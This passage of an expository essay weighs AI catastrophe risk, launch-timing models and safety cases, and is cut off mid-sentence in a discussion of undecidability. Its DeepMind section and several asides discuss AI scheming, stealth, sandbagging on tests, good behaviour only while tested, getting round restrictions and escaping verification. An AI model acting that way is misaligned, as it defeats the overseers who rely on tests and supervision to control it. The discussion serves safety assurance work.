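Suppose a developer calculates that the risk of disaster is one in a million, but the argument behind the calculation has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The total risk is then about 1 in 2,000. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would barely change that total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw. Adding a second, independent argument would help much more. If it also had a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both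 were flawed would be 1 in 400, and the total risk would drop to about 1 in 38,000.

These error rates may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, though mostly of rounding or transcription. Scientists can also make serious errors when the stakes are high. The Los Alamos laboratory, whose physicists had correctly ruled out igniting the atmosphere in 1945, badly misjudged the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb test nine years later. The bomb's designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their model.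 Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

### The collider reviews

Physicists have already had to argue in advance that an experiment would not destroy the world. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. The safety review relied largely on cosmic rays, which have produced similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

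That analysis took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error, far larger than the risk the physicists had calculated.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark, who later became president of the Future of Life Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, and so would observe the same thing even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held.

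The safety review for the Large Hadron Collider was better designed. It addressed the fear that the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth with three arguments, each needed only if the one before it failed. The first was that any black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they were stable and uncharged, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

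Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who wrote the collider's safety review, later spoke of a probability of disaster below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be vastly greater than that, so the figure is hard to take literally. Ord and colleagues considered a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. To stay within that limit, even if the review had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good basis for assuming it was that low without further argument, and thought that the review should not be the last word.

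The collider went ahead, but its physicists had two advantages that AI developers lack. They had a well-tested theory, and cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions many times. AI developers have no natural record of superintelligences to examine.

The chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, $d$, also differs. If the collider review had been flawed, physicists would still have had little positive reason to expect a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, which puts $d$ close to one, so a 5 per cent chance of a flawed argument means nearly a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Somebody who sees AI as a normal technology would put $d$ very low. The two sides could agree that a safety argument was 95 per cent likely to be sound and still reach opposite conclusions about going ahead.

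Critics say that this reasoning could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection is weak for AI because people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny.

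*Big Bang, Low Bar* also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should not restrict people based on probabilities nobody can rigorously estimate. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 also relied on expert judgement rather than large trials, and NASA had to decide that day whether to launch. The comparison is partly fair, but those engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, which is more direct evidence than anyone has about superintelligence.

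### What a year of waiting costs

So far the question has been how small the risk should be. The 2023 letter also asked for positive effects, and then the benefits of going ahead have to count as well. Let $p_0$ be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch a powerful system now, and $p_1$ the chance if they spend another year making it safer. $L$ is the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and $B$ is the number of deaths a year that the system would eventually prevent. Waiting a year saves lives overall, roughly, if

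$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > B$$

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths, which is an extreme assumption, and a catastrophe would kill 8.3 billion people, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 5 per cent to 4 would justify the wait, but lowering it only to 4.5 would not. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

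The case for waiting depends on how much waiting reduces the risk, not on the overall level of risk. A 20 per cent risk that nobody knows how to lower is no reason to wait a year, although it may be an excellent reason never to launch.

The inequality also leaves out future generations. Someone who counted another 100 billion possible future people would accept a delay that reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, even if AI could prevent every death. Much of the disagreement between economists and philosophers who build more elaborate models comes from choices such as whether to count these people.

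### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. A 1 per cent chance of losing a year of life therefore costs about 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The growth is worth 10 per cent, so on these figures people should use the AI. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the cost is about 12 per cent and they should stop at once.

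As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money, so at some point they should stop using the AI even at the lower risk. When they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which Jones represents with $\gamma$ (gamma). If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

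In a second model the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting for different benefits:

| $\gamma$ | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With $\gamma$ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being is already fairly close to its limit. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because it directly offsets the risk of death. The case for developing AI quickly therefore depends heavily on medical advances.

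Jones says his figures for the annual risk are "completely made up" and doesn't offer the model as an answer to whether to shut AI down. He leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though many would think it much worse.

Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in his code, and the corrected version recommended pausing in some cases. The mistake is a small example of the kind of error that Ord and colleagues warn about.

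### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive will die eventually without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching at once increases a person's life expectancy if the chance of immediate death, $x$, satisfies

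$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, he finds that people should wait about eight months when it starts at 20 per cent and a little over nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases they would launch with the risk at about 19 per cent. Waiting another year at that point would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but in his model 2.5 per cent of people would die in the meantime, and most of them would have survived a launch.

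That 2.5 per cent is questionable. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with 40 years left on average have a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, but most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With that rate in his formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent, or slightly higher as today's population ages. Starting from 20 per cent, this would take around a decade instead of eight months. The surgery comparison still holds, but his case for a short delay becomes considerably weaker.

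Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves the analysis of future generations for later work. If people value distant benefits less, they should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life lose much of their value. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

In a more detailed version, safety improves fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom's slogan for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would reach that capability quickly, then pause before using it fully, for months or a few years depending on test results. This is close to the case for stepwise safeguards. It also relies on people still being able to stop and study the system at the most dangerous moment, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

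Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as pushing development into secret military programmes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a simpler model and reaches a similar result with smaller numbers. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that selfish people should take bigger risks than humanity as a whole would want, because they care only about their own survival. Bostrom's model also favours bigger risks for anyone with little time left. The old, the sick and the poor would generally do better with an early launch,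 and the young and comfortable with a late one. No single level of acceptable risk would suit them all, so somebody has to choose one on their behalf.

### Jobs, distribution and power

Calculating a failure rate requires an event that everyone agrees is a failure and a way to count the occasions when it could have happened. For the social effects of AI, both are often missing. If an AI does an accountant's work perfectly and her firm dismisses her, the AI has not failed. Whether society is better off depends partly on whether she finds other work, which no amount of testing the AI would reveal.

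Jones's model has the same limitation, because it gives everyone the average level of consumption. His finding that a 57 per cent rise in consumption is worth a 4 per cent chance of extinction therefore assumes that everyone shares the rise equally. If one person in ten received all of it, average consumption would rise just as far, but with $\gamma$ still at 2, total well-being would increase by less than a quarter as much, and the other nine people would face the risk without any gain in consumption.

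The risk that AI will concentrate power is even harder to quantify. A government with a completely reliable AI could use it to monitor every citizen and make elections meaningless. Greater reliability would make this worse, because the government would no longer depend on officials who might refuse an order. Like extinction, such a change could be permanent, but people would disagree about when it had happened, and those who benefited might call it a success.

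Developers can forecast some social effects before release. A small trial may show how one profession or town responds, but it shows much less about what happens when every firm adopts the same system at once. Forecasts of the total benefit are therefore extremely uncertain, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse them. In Jones's first model, raising the annual risk from 1 per cent to 2 per cent changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of two. So nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that the effects of a very powerful system will be favourable. A legislature could still set a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe and deal with jobs, distribution and power through taxes, competition law and limits on what governments may do with AI.

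## How a written argument for safety is built and tested

If a legislature caps the risk of catastrophe, a developer still has to show that its system stays below the cap. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and several other industries do this with a structured argument called a safety case, which OpenAI has begun to adopt. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that readers should assume the system is unsafe until the safety case persuades them otherwise, so the developer bears the burden of proof.

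### Claims, evidence and doubts

The author of a safety case starts with a top claim, which should be specific enough that someone could show it is false. In a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary AI model, Buhl and colleagues claim that the model has less than a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The author also has to describe the setting in which the claim holds, including who can use the model, which safeguards are running and how long the case stays valid. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and the developer has to write a new one if the model improves by more than that.

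The author then divides the top claim into sub-claims that are small enough to check, and supports each with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence from argument, the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. For example, a test may show that a lift can hold 1,000 kilograms. To conclude that the lift is safe for ten passengers, an engineer must also argue that ten passengers will weigh less than that.

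Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could break the argument. For example, the passengers might bring heavy luggage, or the cable might weaken with age. The engineer can respond with more evidence, claim only that the lift is safe for eight people, or openly accept the remaining risk. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that authors record why they raised each doubt, and especially why they dismissed it, so that reviewers can check their reasoning.

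After the developer finishes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

### From nuclear reactors to AI

In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor on a site without a licence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. Other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then regulators had mostly made companies follow fixed design rules, which gave the companies little reason to look for dangers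 the rules didn't cover.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now expects a satisfactory safety case before each major stage of a plant's life, including design, construction and operation. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes the earliest version as "more a statement of future intent, claims and principles", with detailed evidence to follow. ONR asks for enough to justify the next stage, not for operating data from a reactor that hasn't been built. This partly answers Dean Ball's objection that AI developers cannot produce evidence about a system before they build it.

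AI developers would find the early stages harder than reactor designers do. Engineers design a reactor to a specification and can predict most of its behaviour from physics. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. A safety case written before training would therefore have to depend less on predictions about the model and more on how the developer would contain it, test it and stop the training run.

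There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in any industry, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners think they work. Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to make large comparisons between companies that write safety cases and companies that don't.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

Safety cases for AI mostly use one of three arguments, or a combination of them.

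| Argument | What the developer claims | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm even if it tried | The system fails at tasks it would have to master first | A better model, or better tools for the same model |
| Safeguards | The system might be able to cause the harm, but other measures would stop it | Tests of those measures under realistic pressure | A gap in the measures, or a system that outgrows them |
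| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but will not | Evidence of how it behaves when it has the opportunity | Good behaviour that occurs only during tests |

Inability is the simplest to argue, because a developer doesn't need to know the motives of a system that is too weak to do damage. But this argument stops working as developers make models more capable. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted not to misuse its abilities. Trustworthiness is the hardest to establish, largely because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

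### Does a model help a novice make a pathogen?

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its model does not materially help a novice make a pathogen. This is an inability argument about a person and a model working together. The developer first has to define "novice" and "materially". It might define a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of laboratory experience, and material help as raising that person's chance of success by more than half, compared with using the internet alone. The claim then depends on at least five sub-claims, each of which can be doubted.

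| Sub-claim | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| The test covers the work that novices find hardest | The test leaves out some obstacles, or removes them |
| The people tested are as capable as the novices of concern | A determined person might persist longer or use AI more skilfully |
| The model and tools tested are as capable as those that users will have | Someone might connect the model to better tools |
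| In the test, the model raised success by no more than half | The test had too few participants to show this |
| The result will stay true until the next review | Users may learn, or the developer may update the model |

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial in a physical laboratory of whether AI models help novices do biology. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a kind that researchers use as a tool, not a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the results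 did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are roughly compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate to a quarter of the rate without it to AI raising it from about 7 per cent to about 17 per cent. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

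The trial found no significant difference, but it had little chance of finding a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, their trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

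This is a serious problem for a safety case, because the developer bears the burden of proof. Researchers testing a drug usually assume that it has no effect until the data show otherwise. A developer who likewise assumes that an AI adds no danger shifts the burden to critics. To meet its own burden, the developer should set the largest increase it would tolerate and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The trial's interval extends to 2.62, so it would fail this test with a limit of 1.5 and pass with a limit of 3. The trial can therefore support the claim that these models did not triple novices' success, but not the claim that they gave no material help.

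Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all the participants, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a developer who cites the 0.79 would be unwise to ignore this estimate.

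The trial is also good evidence against judging danger by written tests alone. AI models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, yet novices struggled to turn that knowledge into laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

### Why the result does not transfer to later models

The participants used models available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The trial ended in August 2025, and the researchers published in February 2026. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was selling Astra and Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2. A safety case for either of these newer models could not use the trial to support its third sub-claim, which concerns the model and tools.

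An old result becomes less useful as AI tools and their users improve. The older models in the study often gave participants wrong information on one task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make far fewer such mistakes. People are also getting better at using AI, and four in ten participants with access to it never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

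The trial's results could overstate the danger of ordinary use, because the researchers used models without safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) and provided a fully equipped laboratory. A developer could reasonably use these facts in an argument about safeguards, but not to argue that the model itself is incapable of helping.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose reviewers were 95 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims. All five have to be true for the top claim to follow. If they are independent, the reviewers' confidence that all of them are true is

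$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

A case with five steps that all look strong would therefore leave nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one step is wrong. Reviewers would have to be about 99 per cent confident in each step to be 95 per cent confident in all five.

The sub-claims may not be independent. If the five could be false only together, through one shared mistake, confidence in the whole case would be 95 per cent. If no two could be false at once, it would be 75 per cent. In either case, as in Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance of an error differs from the chance of a disaster, because an error would not necessarily lead to one.

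These percentages are usually judgements, and *Defeater Cards* warns that authors can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of rigour. An author who needed a higher total could raise each figure to 99 per cent. The calculation is more useful for finding weak points. In the pathogen case, no reviewer should give 95 per cent to the fourth sub-claim on the evidence of Hong's trial, so the developer would do better to run a larger trial than to refine the other four sub-claims.

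### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. To do so, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind tested Gemini for both abilities and argued that it did not have enough of either.

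This structure has an advantage over the pathogen case, because the argument works if the model lacks just one of the abilities. If a reader were 80 per cent confident that Gemini lacked sufficient stealth and, independently, 80 per cent confident that it lacked sufficient awareness, they could be 96 per cent confident that it lacked at least one. But if they were only 70 per cent confident that severe harm requires both abilities, the argument would support about 67 per cent confidence overall (0.96 × 0.70), and better tests of Gemini could not raise that above 70 per cent.

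*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) focuses much of its criticism on that assumption. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar supervision would need comparable skill. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had involved no such skill. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases a harmful change got past the normal checks even though nobody had hidden anything.

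CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that a company might look harder for sabotage. But if ordinary checks can miss a harmful change that nobody tried to hide, an AI probably wouldn't need exceptional stealth to get one through.

The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It also had not defined severe harm or specified where the model would be used. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose work affects Search, Android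 and Gmail.

In DeepMind's defence, the reviewers judged the document as support for a decision to deploy, but they had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the document that way or meant it only as research. They also praised the document's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, and regarded most of the gaps as typical of the field. Companies that publish nothing avoid this kind of criticism, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that DeepMind is less careful than its rivals.

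In August 2026, some of the same researchers reused DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which imagines a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They found that working out what the company needed to understand led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. This supports the usual defence of safety cases, that much of their value comes from writing them. Because the company was fictional, the exercise could not show whether the revised system would have been safer in practice.

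### Arguments written after the model exists

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the established method. In other industries, authors start a safety case when design begins and revise it until the system is retired, whereas work on AI has concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development rather than because they passed tests.

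They also found a proposed AI safety case that gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument linking the evidence to the claim. In the lift example, this would mean giving the result of the weight test and leaving the reader to assume that ten passengers weigh less than 1,000 kilograms. Feakins and colleagues warn that such documents can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already believed.

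Their criticism of timing supports the demand for assurance before development. A developer that waits until the model is finished to make its argument has already paid for the training and may have promised the product to customers. It has also lost the chance to remove a danger cheaply, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data. OpenAI's recent rule improves on this by requiring staff to document, before a frontier training run starts, why they expect it to be safe.

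The comparison with aircraft is limited because an aircraft designer can calculate how much stronger a thicker wing will be, while an AI developer often has to train the model to find out how a change to the training data affects it. Early decisions can make an AI safety case stronger, but most of the evidence will still come from tests of the trained model. This is a reason to check the model repeatedly during training instead of waiting until the end.

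### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. According to a safety case completed not long before, the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he described what had gone wrong. The aircraft's original manufacturers had written the safety case without involving the crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod, few of whom even knew it existed. Officials accepted it during a PowerPoint presentation, although the manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230.

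The Haddon-Cave review called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the case therefore saw it as paperwork and did not seriously look for faults.

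The accident is also a warning for advocates of learning through use. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but people grew used to the leaks instead of treating them as a sign of danger. AI companies could make the same mistake with small failures, such as a model that repeatedly tries to get round a restriction without causing damage.

### Preventing a case written to reach its conclusion

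Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would think about managing dangers instead of assuming safety. The name did not catch on, and Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. He also recommended that the documents be short and easy to understand, and that the people who operate and maintain the equipment help to write them. The York safety specialists John McDermid and Tim Kelly, whose concerns he shared, suggested that writers argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and identify where more work is needed.

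Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces to write these documents themselves instead of hiring industry to do it. This made sense for the Nimrod, because the crews' lives depended on getting the argument right. The recommendation applies poorly to AI. An AI company already writes its own safety cases, as both the manufacturer and, during internal deployment, the operator, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm do not work there. Having outsiders challenge the company's arguments is therefore at least as important as having its own staff write them.

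Diagrams may not help much either. Many safety engineers draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a chart that connects the top claim to its sub-claims and evidence. Feakins and colleagues recommend it for AI because it lets readers follow the argument. Haddon-Cave had seen charts several yards long, and warned that an author who starts with the goal of showing that a system is safe may fill in whatever boxes lead to that conclusion. Readers can also mistake a complicated chart for a strong argument.

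As a more direct remedy, the reviewers of DeepMind's case tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument against an important part of DeepMind's reasoning. In one, they argued that behavioural tests alone could not justify a decision with such serious consequences. In another, they argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on human supervision, because an AI can produce more work than people can check. The reviewers also recommend that outsiders list the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list, because people who have seen a list tend to overlook whatever is missing from it.

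A well-argued safety document could still mislead a decision-maker who does not understand it, and this becomes more likely as companies use AI to write them. In their August paper, Barrett and colleagues propose that anyone who approves a system should first show that they can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions and challenge it. They designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. In a simple, inexpensive version, a board member could be asked before a vote to name the weakest step in the argument and explain what evidence would change their mind.

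Outside review takes longer. Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case, which adds up to roughly four months of work for one person. Working full time, they could have finished in about three weeks, well within the 60 to 90 days of Amodei's proposed waiting period. But they completed only one round of criticism of a published document, without access to the model or to confidential evidence. The developer would still need time to respond, and the reviewers would need time to check whether its changes had solved the problems.

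## Whether control over a more capable system can be verified in advance

A safety case can be no stronger than its evidence, and nobody yet has experience with a system more capable than all existing ones. Some researchers hope to use mathematical proof instead. Most developers rely on tests, measurements of what happens inside a model, and the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

### Guaranteed safe AI

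Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want the developers of the riskiest systems to provide a numerical guarantee, such as an upper limit on the chance of serious harm. They compare AI today with civil engineering in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. They doubt that testing alone could reduce AI failures in the same way. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

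The proposal has three parts, which are easiest to see in an invented example where an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would be a set of equations for how the temperature responds to each command.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of the tank exceeding 200°C stay below one in a million per year.
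- The verifier is a program that determines whether the AI's commands meet the specification according to the world model. It also produces a proof that other people can check.

The equipment carries out a command only if the verifier can show that the command is safe, so this works without anyone having to understand the AI.

The difficulty increases quickly when the AI's task is more complex than heating a tank. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to cover much of human life. "Harm" is also vague, and people would disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

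Engineers have verified systems much smaller than a frontier AI model. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 9,000 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. In 2017, another group proved some properties of neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. Later tools can handle far larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether tiny changes to a picture could alter how the network labels it. A frontier model has many billions of adjustable numbers and does open-ended work. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that present methods cannot guarantee that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations, according to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*.

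### When the world differs from the model

A proof about the tank applies only while the equations describe the tank. If someone fills it with a different liquid, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer shows that the tank is safe. The seL4 proofs had a similar gap. They did not cover timing, so they offered no protection against Meltdown and Spectre, flaws disclosed in 2018 that let programs extract secrets by timing a processor's work.

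Dalrymple and colleagues show how such errors can accumulate. Suppose the chance that the world model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI will meet the specification for $n$ steps. The chance that it will do so in the real world is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the world model has an error rate of one in 100,000 per step, the proof guarantees a 99 per cent chance of avoiding harm over 1,000 steps, but a chance of less than one in 20,000 over a million steps. The AI may do much better than that, because many errors in the world model would cause no harm, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it.

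People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow for a range of human behaviours without predicting which will occur, and that the verifier could check every possibility. This would make the proof more trustworthy but the AI less useful. A self-driving car that had to avoid hitting pedestrians whatever they did could never pass one at speed, because the pedestrian might jump into the road.

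Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out elaborate plans, and that if an AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI trying to escape would need to predict only one route that worked, whereas the verifier has to account for all of them. The AI's model of the world might also be unreadable to people, and they accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability. They argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down where people can challenge them.

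### The argument from undecidability

Some computer scientists think such a guarantee is impossible even in principle. Their argument starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a second program, D, that uses H to predict whether a program stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever, so H is wrong in both cases.

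Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, apply this result to harm. Suppose a checker could always determine whether running a program would harm people. Take any program $T$ with an input $I$, and run it cut off from the outside world, where it can do no damage. Then add an instruction that harms people and takes effect only after $T$ has finished. If we call the combined program HaltHarm, then

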